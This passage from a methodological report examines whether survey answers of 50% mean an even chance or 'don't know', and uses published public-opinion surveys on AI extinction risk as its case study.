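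Enke and Graeber call the 50 in this formula a *cognitive default*, the answer a person would give without thinking about the question. The person then works out a rough answer and combines it with the default. The rougher the answer seems to them, the less weight they give it.

To test the idea, researchers asked 1,000 people for the percent chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a certain amount a year later. The amount varied at random between $62 and $134, so that the historical probability ranged from 1% to 99%. On the next screen, people said how certain they were that the best possible guess, given the information they had, was within one percentage point of theirs. *Cognitive uncertainty* is 100% minus that certainty, so a person who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. People were less than fully certain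 about 97% of the forecasts.

The more uncertain half of the sample gave answers closer to 50%. They overestimated the probability of outcomes that had been rare in the past and underestimated the probability of those that had been common. Enke and Graeber also divided the sample into four groups by uncertainty, and the more uncertain the group, the less closely its answers followed the historical probabilities.

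Past returns are an imperfect benchmark, since a person may have good reasons to expect next year to be different. So Enke and Graeber also used a task with a correct answer. A computer picked one of two bags of coloured balls and drew one or more balls from it, and people estimated how likely it was to have picked bag A. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, people with no cognitive uncertainty raised their answers by about 7 points on average, and people with a cognitive uncertainty of 50% raised theirs by about 5.

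This could still be a coincidence if unsure people also happen to prefer middling numbers. Enke and Graeber therefore made the task harder for some participants by writing the numbers as arithmetic problems. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 48%, and the answers moved closer to the middle. This is good evidence that difficulty itself causes at least some of the pull toward the middle.

Enke and Graeber estimated the default from the bag experiments to be very close to 50%. That might be because there were two bags, as Nadia would expect, or because 50 is the middle of the scale. In the 2019 version of their paper, they reported that answers moved towards zero when they used ten bags instead of two without changing the correct probability. This supports the idea that the default depends on the number of possibilities. In the 2023 version, they describe the results of their tests of this idea as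 mixed, so the question is open.

It is harder to say how well the formula would describe answers about extinction from AI. The certainty question asked people whether they had made good use of their information, not whether they had enough of it. Nadia might be quite sure that 50% is the best guess for someone who knows nothing, and she would then score as having little cognitive uncertainty.

Very low answers also limit how strong the pull can be. If the default is 50, someone who answers 1% must have a *w* of at least 0.98, because a smaller weight would raise the answer above 1% even if they believed the chance was zero. Rethink Priorities estimated that around 1% was the most common answer to its question about extinction from AI, so the people who gave it can't have moved their answers far towards 50. Either the pull affects only some respondents, or the default for such an extreme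 event is well below 50. Enke and Graeber allow for a lower default, since they think it may depend partly on what answers make sense in the context.

### Empty answers at other numbers

Gouret found a way to identify answers that seem to contain no information, whatever number the person gives. He used a telephone survey from 1999 to 2001 that asked Americans about $1,000 invested in a mutual fund. People first gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment might be worth a year later. Then they gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which a computer chose based on their first two answers.

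Suppose a man says an investment could be worth anything from $600 to $1,100. He is next asked for the chance that it will be worth more than $500. By his own account it can't fall below $600, so he should say 100%, or close to it. If he says 50%, he can't be using the same beliefs for both answers.

Gouret allowed for people who take "lowest possible" loosely by accepting up to a 10% chance that the value would end up at or below their lowest figure. The man's answer should then be at least 90%, so 50% is at least 40 points too low. He called an answer uninformative if it was off by 40 points or more. Gouret could apply the test to 72% of the 1,231 people in his main sample. For the others, the first amount fell between their lowest and highest figures, so almost any answer could have been consistent with those figures.

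In the three rounds of the survey, at least 70%, 66% and 55% of the 50s were uninformative. These are minimums because 50s that couldn't be tested weren't counted as uninformative. For comparison, the 2008 Health and Retirement Study asked people directly what they had meant by a 50 about the stock market, and 62% said they were unsure about the chances.

But 50s made up only 60% to 65% of the uninformative answers in that sample. Most of the rest were other multiples of five, though four in the first round were not. Uninformative answers other than 50 made up at least 7% of all answers in every round. Gouret concludes that 50s account for at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified, although the figure was 74% in a smaller sample of 979 people for whom he could work out a full set of expectations.

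Gouret set the cut-off at exactly the distance where 50s start to count as uninformative, so with a slightly stricter one he would have found no uninformative 50s. He argues that an answer 40 points away from what the person has just implied is uninformative, which seems fair. A looser cut-off would have added answers like 60% to the uninformative group but no more 50s, which is why he says "at most". Failing the test also doesn't prove that somebody has no idea, since a person on the telephone can mishear an amount or lose track of the question.

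These figures exclude people who said they didn't know. Of the 1,651 people interviewed, 24% didn't give a lowest and a highest amount, and nine in ten of those said "don't know". Many of the remaining answers still made no sense.

Some other methods can't detect completely uninformative answers other than 50, such as a 20 or an 80, because they assume there are none. Kleinjans and van Soest made this assumption in their model, which attributed most 50s in the Health and Retirement Study to rounding.

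### What removing the 50s would fix

An average alone doesn't show which of these habits produced it. As an invented example, suppose that 100 people all believe the chance of extinction from AI is 2%. In the first case, 20 of them answer 50 and the rest answer 2. In the second, everyone moves their answer towards the middle with a *w* of 0.8. In the third, 20 people pick numbers haphazardly, spread evenly from 5 to 95, and the rest answer 2.

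| What people do | Mean | Median | Share answering at least 50% | Mean after removing the 50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answer 50 | 11.6% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Everyone shades their answer | 11.6% | 11.6% | 0% | 11.6% |
| 20 answer haphazardly | 11.6% | 2% | 10% | 11.6% |

The mean is the same in all three cases, but removing the 50s corrects it only in the first. Enke and Graeber point out that their formula fits haphazard answers as well as shading. If people give their own belief with probability *w* and otherwise choose at random around 50, the average is the same as if they had all shaded their answers towards 50. So an average pulled towards 50 doesn't prove that any individual shaded their answer.

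To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to look at the whole set of answers. If ignorance mostly produces 50s, answers should spike at 50, and unsure people who gave other numbers should answer much like everyone else. Mandel and Irwin saw roughly this pattern when they left out answers around 50 and the medians moved into the intended ranges. If unsure people instead shade their answers toward 50, their answers should still be closer to 50 than other people's after the analyst removes the spike. They should also give higher answers than others about unlikely events and lower answers about likely ones, which a survey can check by asking about both.

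Haphazard answers should change when the question is repeated, and they should often contradict the person's other answers, as in Gouret's data. Enke and Graeber gave some of the bag problems twice and found that people with more cognitive uncertainty changed their answers more (the correlation was 0.30, where 1 would be perfect). All three habits could easily occur in the same survey, and Nadia's 50 adds a further complication because it is in the same spike as Colin's. A different list of futures might separate them, because Nadia would change her number to match the list.

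The median barely reacts to a few don't-know 50s, but it doesn't correct for people shading their answers toward 50%. In the second row of the table, it is nearly six times what people believe. An analyst could try to undo the shading by running the formula backwards, since (11.6 − 10)/0.8 gives the original 2%. But this requires a separate *w* for each person. With a *w* of 0.8 for everyone, a respondent who answered 1% would be assigned a belief of about −11%, which is impossible. Confidence ratings might help to estimate the weights, though they don't directly measure how far people moved their answers.

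To deal with haphazard answers, an analyst would have to identify the unreliable respondents, whatever number they gave. Some of them raise the mean, but those who pick 0 without thinking lower it, and they are very hard to spot on a question where many people sincerely answer 0 or 1.

Gouret compared a correction limited to the 50s with a broader one. Among people whose answers were consistent, those who thought the stock market was riskier also expected higher returns, as economists would predict. He measured how much of the variation in expected returns this relationship explained. In the first round of the survey, leaving out the people he couldn't test, it explained 11% for all 247 respondents, 43% after he removed the 42 with uninformative 50s, and more than 60% after he also removed the 16 with uninformative answers at other numbers.

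## How can a "don't know" 50 be told from an even-chance 50?

Gouret could spot empty answers because his survey asked each person several linked questions about the same investment. A pollster who asks only for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 has nothing to check Colin's 50 against, so the survey needs at least one more question.

### Asking people what they meant

A *follow-up probe* is a second question about what a person meant by the number they just gave. The Health and Retirement Study used one with people who put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. It asked whether they thought they were about as likely to die before 75 as to live to 75 or beyond, or were "just unsure about the chances". Hudomiet and Willis report that about two-thirds said they were just unsure, close to the 62% who said so about the stock market in 2008.

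It is a little odd that the two figures are so similar. Most people know more about their own health than about next year's share prices, so you might expect fewer of them to be unsure about their own survival. Maybe people with a clear view of their health rarely answer 50, and the people who do answer 50 are as unsure about their survival as they would be about share prices. Or maybe "just unsure" is an easy answer that about two-thirds of people will give whatever the subject. In that case the probe would produce a similar figure in a survey about AI, and we wouldn't learn much from it.

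The two options also overlap. Ruth is far from certain of her 50%, so she could truthfully choose either. Nadia would choose "equally likely" even though she knows nothing about AI.

The Health and Retirement Study's probe has no option for people who use 50 to mean "average", as some in Waller and colleagues' survey seem to have done. Written comments from participants in another UK study, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, suggest that some of them did the same.

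A probe also relies on people knowing why they chose their number. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, interviewers asked members of the public what they would consider a high risk of cancer. The answers ran from 0.5% to 60%, and over half were unclear about why they had picked their number. They were judging what counts as "high" rather than how likely something was, but a person who can't explain a number will probably find it hard to say whether it was an estimate, and may answer the probe as casually as the original question.

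### Does a probe talk people out of their answers?

In conversation, asking "Do you really mean that?" suggests that the first answer was wrong, and many people back down. The Health and Retirement Study's follow-up question came only after an answer of 50, and "just unsure" is a modest, respectable reply. Ruth might choose it because she would rather not defend a one-in-two chance of extinction to a stranger.

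But Colin may also stand by the number he has just given rather than admit that it meant nothing, especially when "about equally likely" sounds so much like what he said. The two-thirds figure alone doesn't show whether a probe more often makes people disown answers they meant or defend answers they didn't mean.

A survey could measure part of this by asking for the chance that a fair coin will land heads, then asking the same follow-up question about that answer. Anyone who answers 50 and then says they were "just unsure" has backed away from a correct answer. The coin question would probably understate the problem, because people can stand by 50% much more easily for a coin than for human extinction.

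### Asking everyone

People who answer 20 or 70 might also say they are unsure if someone asked them. If two-thirds of them did, the same share as among people who answer 50, there would be no reason to single out the 50s. An interviewer who probes only the 50s can't rule this out. The Health and Retirement Study's wording wouldn't work for other answers, because "equally likely" makes sense only after a 50.

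Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) used a follow-up question that can be asked after any number. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether they had given "a good estimate" or didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50 than after giving other numbers. This comparison is better evidence that 50 is special than the two-thirds figure, but it doesn't show that every 50 meant "don't know" or that every other number was a considered estimate.

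The study also helps to settle whether people with less education and lower numeracy answer 50 more often because they have no number in mind or because they round coarsely. If they were only rounding, many of them should have answered 50 and called it a good estimate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found instead that saying "don't know" statistically accounted for the link between answering 50 and low education or numeracy. That fits the idea that these people had no number in mind, but it isn't proof, because less numerate people may also be readier to say "don't know" when they do have a rough idea.

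To test whether people were telling the truth about not knowing, the researchers checked how closely the answers followed people's age, diseases and visits to specialists, which the answers should be related to. They used the same kind of check in their later Dutch survey. The links were weaker for answers that people had explained as "don't know". If people had said "don't know" more or less at random, those answers should have followed age and illness about as closely as the rest. So the follow-up question did pick up a real difference in quality, although bunching at 50 may explain some of the weakness in the links. When many answers in a group are exactly 50, they can't vary much with age, whatever people meant by them.

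An AI survey has no equivalent of age or illness to check the answers against, but researchers could ask people how worried they are about AI. If those who say "don't know" about their 50 are no more worried than people who answered 5%, while the others who answered 50 are far more worried, the probe is probably separating the two groups correctly.

"A good estimate" is a high bar for a question about extinction, and even Ruth might not want to call any number a *good* estimate. If she doesn't, and the only alternative is "don't know", she will be counted with Colin. An option such as "a rough guess" would help, though the analyst would then have to decide how to treat those answers.

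### What errors do to the count

Suppose that 100 people in a survey answer 50, and 60 of them have no idea what the chances are. Suppose also that a probe correctly flags 80% of those 60 but wrongly flags 20% of the 40 who meant an even chance (these rates are invented).

| | Flagged as "don't know" | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't-know 50s | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Even-chance 50s | 8 | 32 | 40 |
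| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The probe flags 56 people, which is close to the true 60 because its errors partly cancel out. It misclassifies 20 people. Of the 56 flagged answers, 48 (86%) really are don't-know 50s. Of the 44 answers that the analyst keeps, 12 (27%) still come from people like Colin.

That 86% depends on how many don't-know 50s there were. If only 10 of the 100 people had no idea, the same probe would flag 8 of them and 18 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of the flags would be right. A probe that works well for survival questions could therefore do badly in an AI survey, even with the same error rates.

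If an analyst knows the error rates, the count is easy to correct. Let *F* be the share of 50s that the probe flags, *c* the share of don't-know 50s that it catches, and *w* the share of even-chance 50s that it wrongly flags. The true share of don't-know 50s, *D*, is then:

*D* = (*F* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

In the example, this gives (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, the correct value. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't be used to identify the 20 people in the wrong column.

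The formula also shows that the two-thirds flagged in the Health and Retirement Study could correspond to quite different true shares. With the rates in the example, it would mean that 78% of the 50s were don't-know 50s. If the probe caught 95% of the don't-know 50s but also wrongly flagged 40% of the others, the true share would be 48%. Without measuring the error rates, it is hard to choose between these figures.

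### Confidence ratings

Some surveys ask for a *confidence rating*, or how sure people are of their number. This measures something different from a probe, though it seems gentler because it works for every answer and doesn't suggest that the answer was wrong.

A woman might put the chance of extinction at 5% but have little confidence in that estimate, and she wouldn't be surprised if a well-informed friend talked her into 1% or 20%. Colin never made an estimate, so the question "How confident are you in your estimate?" doesn't apply to him. He might choose the lowest rating, or the middle one because he doesn't know how to answer this question either. Nadia, who trusts her reasoning, might choose a high rating.

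The UK study *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* asked about some of these things separately. For each of 20 causes of death, participants said how likely they were to die from it before age 81, how certain they were of that estimate, and how much they thought they knew about the risk. Ruth and Nadia might give the same certainty rating, but they would differ on how much they knew. Asking about knowledge is therefore useful in an AI survey, although a person can know a lot about AI and still have no idea how likely extinction is.

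An analyst who wants to remove people without a number also has to decide how low a rating must be. Imagine that ten people answer 50 and rate their confidence from 0 to 100 as follows:

0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 90

Three of the ten answers are don't-know 50s if ratings below 25 count as "no idea", and seven are if ratings up to 50 count. Both cutoffs are arbitrary because neither marks a real change from having a vague number in mind to having none, so the analyst can get almost any result by moving the cutoff.

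In 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 825 US adults how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience existed, or would exist by certain dates, and then how confident they were in their estimates. The median confidence was 52% on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident". An analyst who treated everyone up to "somewhat confident" as having no idea could lose nearly half the sample, including people who had answered 5 or 80. The survey also asked for only one confidence rating for all the estimates, even from someone who was sure that no AI had subjective experience in 2024 but had no idea about 2100.

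Confidence ratings are more useful for comparing groups, because this requires no cut-off. If people who answer 50 are clearly less confident than people who answer 30 or 70, the 50s probably include more answers that reflect ignorance, even if nobody can tell which ones.

Extra ratings also have drawbacks. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, point out that a separate question about uncertainty doubles the number of answers people have to give. A person's confidence may also change between answering the main question and rating that confidence.

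### Asking for a range

A survey can ask people for the lowest and highest numbers they think the chance could be, instead of asking how sure they are. Ruth might say 45 to 55, or 30 to 70 if she is more cautious. Colin should say 0 to 100. Their ranges show the difference between them, without the question having to mention ignorance.

Ellerby and colleagues developed a quick way to tell the two apart, in which people draw an ellipse around part of a scale. A small ellipse in the middle means a neutral answer, and one that stretches across the whole scale means "don't know". To test whether people use the width sensibly, the researchers varied how clear the questions were, how much information people had, and how much the right answer varied. The widths changed with all three. So people can express uncertainty this way, at least when they understand what the width is for.

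But people who lack knowledge tend to give ranges that are narrower than their knowledge justifies, a common form of overconfidence that Ellerby and colleagues replicated. Colin might say 30 to 70 because "0 to 100" feels like a silly answer, and his range would then look just like a cautious Ruth's.

The results for 50s in particular are discouraging. Hudomiet and Willis describe a survey in which Manski and Molinari asked Americans what range of probabilities they had in mind when they answered. About half said their answer was exact, and the rest gave ranges averaging 18 points wide. Hudomiet and Willis would have expected people who answered 50 to give wider ranges than people who answered 10 or 15, but the data showed no such strong pattern.

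This is all the more surprising because ranges around 50% should be somewhat wider even if the people who give them know as much as everyone else. A range around 10% can extend only 10 points down, while a range around 50% can extend 50 points in either direction.

People may have understood "exact" differently. Ruth may mean that she believes 50 and not 49, while Colin may mean only that 50 is his answer and he has nothing to add. Mandel and Irwin suspected something similar of people who gave the same number as their lowest and highest, so an analyst shouldn't take a range of zero width as a sign of certainty. The question works better if it includes an instruction for people who have no idea, such as "If you think it could be anything, enter 0 and 100."

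### Offering "don't know"

Colin might not have typed 50 if the survey had offered an "I don't know" button. Adding one would be simpler than letting him give a misleading number and then asking him about it.

Accepting "don't know" when people volunteer it isn't enough to tell the two kinds of 50 apart. The Health and Retirement Study records it as an answer, but in 1998 only 5% of respondents refused to answer its probability questions, while 15% of the answers were 50. In Gouret's data, too, many people gave numbers that didn't reflect a real estimate, although others had said "don't know". Some people need to see the option before they will use it, and others think a number is more helpful.

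A visible "don't know" button has the opposite problem, because people who do have some idea may press it. Ellerby and colleagues note that uncertainty comes in degrees, whereas a "don't know" option forces people to either give their best guess or withhold it. Someone who thinks the chance is "small, maybe a few percent, but who knows?" might give a number or press the button. If most people like this press it and convinced pessimists don't, the average of the remaining answers will be too high.

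Seligman and Fisch (2022), in *Efficacy in Measuring Financial Knowledge Dont Know Survey Responses*, report that people who answer "don't know" to financial quiz questions may know the answer, and that making them guess is informative. Pollsters can't check guesses about extinction against a correct answer, as quiz researchers can, but they can still ask people who say "don't know" to guess and record those guesses separately from the other answers.

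The button is most informative if only some people see it. Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000 and shows it to one of them:

| | No button | With button | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 50 | 120 | 70 | −50 |
| Give another number | 880 | 830 | −50 |
| Choose "I don't know" | – | 100 | +100 |

The button seems to have drawn away 50 of the 120 people (42%) who would have answered 50, but only 6% of those who would have given another number. This invented result would be good evidence that ignorance is concentrated at 50, and getting it didn't require anyone to explain or disown an answer. But it wouldn't show which people in the first group had no idea. With groups of this size, chance also makes the estimate imprecise, and the real fall in the number of 50s could be anywhere from about 25 to 75.

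### Patterns across questions

If a survey contains several percentage questions, an analyst can look for answers that don't make sense together. Imagine that someone gives 50% for the chance of human extinction within 10 years, within 50 years and within 100 years. The longer periods include the shorter ones, so the chance over 100 years is the chance over the first 10 years plus whatever the next 90 add. If *q* is the chance that humanity dies out in those 90 years after surviving the first 10, then:

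50% = 50% + (50% × *q*)

This works only if *q* is zero. The person would have to believe that humanity has an even chance of surviving the next decade and, if it survives, faces no risk of extinction in the following 90 years. It is much more likely that they typed 50 three times without working out the odds.

With AI, however, a few people might believe something close to this, because they think that within ten years humanity will either lose control of AI or work out how to control it for good. Three 50s in a row are therefore a strong reason for suspicion, but a probe would still be useful. A person can also have a fairly good idea about the next decade and no idea about the next century. They may answer 1% for 10 years and 50% for 100, which would look sensible even though the 50 means "don't know".

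Asking the opposite question doesn't help much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and how likely it was that one would *never* exist. These probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so a person who answers 80 to both has made a mistake. But a person who says "fifty-fifty" to everything gives answers that add up to exactly 100, so this check doesn't catch them.

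Economists have used patterns of rounding in a similar way. Giustinelli and colleagues build on a method that Manski and Molinari proposed in 2010, which uses all the percentages a person gives in the Health and Retirement Study. If somebody uses only 0, 50 and 100, their 50 is probably very coarse, and could mean anything from 25% to 75% if they choose the nearest of the three. If somebody else answers 10, 30, 50 and 80, they seem to round to the nearest 10, and their 50 means roughly 45% to 55%. The analyst replaces each answer with a range like these without asking another question.

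Giustinelli and colleagues applied this to answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. This matters for a survey about unlikely disasters, because a person who distinguishes carefully between 1%, 2% and 5% may still use 50 loosely.

The method needs many questions. The Health and Retirement Study asked between 22 and 38 about probabilities each time, but an AI survey may have only two or three. Researchers could add questions about health or money, but Giustinelli and colleagues found that people round somewhat differently in different subjects, so the answers would be an imperfect guide to how people round when asked about AI. The method also turns Colin's 50 into a wide range around 50, although he had no range in mind. It can show that an answer is imprecise,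 but not why.

Hudomiet and Willis make a bolder assumption about why people answer 50. In their model, a person has many possible probabilities in mind and reports the most plausible one, or says 50 if no single value stands out. For a very uncertain person who leans to one side, the most plausible value may be at the end of the scale, which would explain many of the 0s and 100s. Hudomiet and Willis then use people's answers to estimate how uncertain different groups are.

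They had good reason to doubt the 50s. Even among people over 84, few of whom will live to 100, 16% of the answers about surviving to their target age were 50. The researchers could check their model against who had died eight years later, and it estimated the chances of unlikely events more accurately than a model in which people simply report their average belief. Answers about extinction can't be checked this way. The model also describes groups, so it can't be used to distinguish Ruth's 50 from Colin's.

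### Explaining the scale first

Researchers can also try to prevent don't-know 50s by telling people in advance what the numbers mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* included its definition of 50% in a list of five. In the other four, 100% meant certain, 0% meant never, above 50% meant more likely than not, and below 50% meant less likely than not. The list appeared again with later questions about probability.

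This should help people who use 50 to mean "average" or "moderately worried", because it tells them to give a smaller number for a smaller chance. Colin would still have had to give a number, because the survey offered "I don't know" on many of its other questions but only a scale from 0% to 100% on these. Everyone who gave percentages saw the definitions, so it is impossible to tell how many more 50s there would have been without them.

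Other people in the same survey were asked for the years by which an AI system with subjective experience would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. This format rules out "fifty-fifty" as an answer because people have to give a year. But they couldn't answer "never", and the researchers warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. The format would be much worse for extinction, because many people would want to answer "never".

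Defining 50% for respondents can also distort their answers to a probe. Someone who has just been told that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely" may be embarrassed to admit a minute later that they used it to mean something else. Fewer people would then report a don't-know 50, partly because the definition had stopped some from giving one and partly because others had learned what reply was expected.

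### A question sequence for an AI survey

These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine a few of them, for example in the sequence below. Each question would have its own screen, and people couldn't go back to change earlier answers.

| Step | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is the percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? You can enter any number from 0 to 100, including decimals." | Everyone; a random half also see an "I don't know" button |
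| 2 | "What is the percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2035?" | Everyone, with the same choices as before |
| 3 | "For 2100, you answered [number]%. Which of these is closest to what you meant?" | Everyone who gave a number, whatever it was |
| 4 | "What are the lowest and highest numbers you think the chance could be? If you think it could be anything, enter 0 and 100." | Everyone who gave a number |

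The options in step 3 would appear in random order, except for the last:

- "I think the chance is about [number]%."
- "I have a rough idea, and [number]% is somewhere near it."
- "I have no idea what the chance is."
- "I meant something else." (with space to explain)

The question about 2100 would come first so that the other questions couldn't affect the main result. Anyone who presses "I don't know" would then be asked for a guess, which the analyst would store separately. Everyone who gives a number, not only those who answer 50, would get the same follow-up question, so the analyst could compare people who answer 50 with those who answer 10 or 30.

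Three people who all answer 50 for 2100 might go through the sequence like this:

| | Chance by 2035 | What they meant | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15% | About 50% | 35 to 65 |
| Colin | 50% | No idea | 0 to 100 |
| Nadia | 50% | About 50% | 0 to 100 |

The probe alone would group Nadia with Ruth, and the range alone would group her with Colin. Together they show that she holds 50% as a probability but has no evidence behind it. Real answers will be less consistent. If Colin says he has no idea and then gives a range of 45 to 55, the analyst needs a rule for classifying his answer, and should write it down before seeing the data. Otherwise the analyst could easily choose the rule that gives the most interesting headline.

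Definitions of the scale are worth adding if the pollster wants the best estimate of what people believe. But if the aim is to find out how many 50s meant "don't know" in earlier surveys without definitions, the new survey should leave them out too.

The questions also need to be short. Chin and Bruine de Bruin, in *Wording of Stock Market Expectations Questions*, suggest that complicated wording may be one reason so many people skip the stock-market questions in the Health and Retirement Study. Before the main survey, it would be sensible to have a few dozen people think aloud while answering, as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin did. If people who are plainly guessing keep choosing "I have a rough idea", the options need rewriting.

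An ordinary poll may be too small to estimate precisely how many 50s mean "don't know". If 10% of 1,000 people answer 50, the analyst has only 100 such answers. If the probe flags 56 of them as "don't know", the margin of error on that 56% is about 10 percentage points either way, even before allowing for people who misreport what they meant.

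## What do AI extinction surveys show about answers of 50%?

A search found no survey that asked people who answered 50% about extinction from AI what they meant, although a small or unpublished one may well exist. The surveys described below also don't report how many people answered exactly 50%. So there seems to be no direct evidence of how often people give that answer to mean "don't know".

The closest evidence on answers of 50% is the Existential Risk Observatory's impression that many people just give a number, which isn't specific to 50%. But the published results do limit how many people could have answered 50% in some surveys, and they suggest that people also choose much lower numbers loosely.

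### Surveys that asked about extinction from AI

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Using a statistical model to adjust for differences between the participants and the US population, such as age, education, income and party, it estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%. Using an additional model, it estimated that 13% of people would answer exactly 0.

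These figures and the graphs in the full write-up, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023), estimate how all US adults would answer. A model that fits a smooth curve to the answers can flatten a spike at a single number. Rethink Priorities used an extra model to estimate the share of people who would answer exactly 0, but the text of the write-up gives no such estimate for 50. Anyone with the raw answers could count the 50s.

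The median answer is 15% and the mean is 26%, which shows that many people gave fairly high numbers. Out of every 100 people, about 50 answer 15% or less, and 13 of those answer 0. The lower half therefore can't average more than (13 × 0 + 37 × 15)/50, or about 11%. For the mean of all 100 to be 26%, the upper half has to average between 41% and 52%. Many answers of 50% would produce an average like that, but so would answers spread evenly from 15% to 80%, with hardly any at 50%.

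Elsey and Moss excluded people who failed either of two attention checks. This removes people who click through without reading, but Colin reads the question and would pass. The survey took only about four minutes and paid a fixed sum, so people had little reason to spend long choosing a number.

Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had polled 2,444 US adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years, letting them answer in words. An estimated 66% of the public thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, about half gave a probability of 15% or more. Since 66% and 50% add up to 116%, at least 16% of the public would give both answers if nobody had changed their mind in between.

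People probably hadn't changed their minds much, because their worry about AI was nearly the same in both polls. But the time frame had changed, and someone can sensibly call extinction "not at all likely" within 10 years and give it a 20% chance by 2100. If the time frame explains only part of the gap, some people give numbers that are higher than the likelihood they would describe in words. Colin would be one of them if he thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched but still types 50, and so would someone who writes 20 for "not at all likely".

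For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues recruited 400 registered US voters online in October 2023. They dropped four who had failed all the attention checks and asked the rest about 18 risks from advanced AI in random order. One question was how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two". People answered with a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%.

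The slider had labels every 20%, including at 40% and 60% but not at 50%. Someone who wanted to answer "fifty-fifty" had to find the middle without a label, and may have landed on 49 or settled for 40 or 60. Any extra answers that the labels attracted to 40 and 60 would make an excess at 50 harder to measure.

The starting point could also hide people who have no idea how likely extinction is. Colin might leave the handle at 0 because he doesn't know where to put it. Depending on how the software records an untouched slider, he would then either be missing from the results or appear to think extinction is impossible. People probably also worked quickly. They rated both the likelihood and the impact of each risk, on 36 sliders in all, and half of the voters finished the whole survey in 10.3 minutes or less, which is at most about 17 seconds per slider.

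Voters thought extinction and the other existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were less likely than economic or ethical problems but would do more damage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues show the average for extinction in a chart but don't report in the text how many voters chose 50. They have put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can check.

Everybody rated the same 18 risks, so an analyst could check whether the people who chose 50 for extinction have the habit seen in the Dutch survey and also set the slider near 50 for privacy, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. Nobody asked them what they meant by 50, so the data could show an excess of 50s but not how much of it comes from people like Colin.

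More recent work hasn't filled the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that included both experts and members of the public. The only estimate it reports from the public is a 35% chance of a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. It gives estimates from experts but none from the public for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

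### When the middle answer has a label

Some surveys ask people to choose from a list of ranges, each with a label in words. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this format at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments.

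Before and after the event, people gave the probability that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody did much to hold AI companies back. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip". About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

The median answer before the talk was in the coin-flip range. Kestin and Soares report it as 50%, but respondents could only choose a range, which Kestin and Soares then converted to its midpoint. Someone who thought the chance was 42% and someone who thought it was 58% would both be counted as answering 50%.

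The published figures don't show how many people chose the coin-flip range before the talk, but it may have been anywhere from 7 to 34 of the 89 people, or 8% to 38%. Of the 89, 57%, or 51 people, answered 40% or higher, so 38 answered lower. The median is the 45th answer from the bottom, and it fell in the coin-flip range, so at least 7 people must have chosen that range. If more than 34 had chosen it, the average couldn't have been as high as the reported 50.5%.

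The label "a coin flip" may, like a definition of 50%, stop people from choosing the middle to mean "moderate" or "average". But people also say "a coin flip" when they have no idea, much like "fifty-fifty", and the question had no "I don't know" option for Colin to choose.

Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were in their answer, on a five-point scale starting at "not at all confident (pure guess)". Before the talk, the average was 2.72, just below the midpoint, and 17% were very or completely confident. Kestin and Soares don't break confidence down by the probability people gave. They report only that people who raised their probability after the talk also tended to become more confident. Comparing the confidence of people who chose the coin-flip range with that of people who chose the ranges next to it could give the best evidence so far of don't-know answers about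 extinction from AI.

People's estimates before the talk had no significant link to whether they changed their answer afterwards. This counts slightly against the idea that ignorance was concentrated in the middle, because people with no idea should be easier to persuade than people with a considered view. Newcomers were indeed easier to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, compared with 22% of the 32 who had heard a great deal. But only 35 people changed their answer, and a test for a steady trend from low to high estimates could easily miss a group in the middle that behaves differently.

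Above all, the audience was self-selected, since these people chose to spend an evening hearing about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same statement. Almost half said they had heard a great deal about the arguments or were experts, and only one person had heard nothing. The audience probably had a much larger share of people like Ruth, and a smaller share of people like Colin, than the country does. Its median answer of "roughly a coin flip" is therefore almost no evidence of what the public believes.

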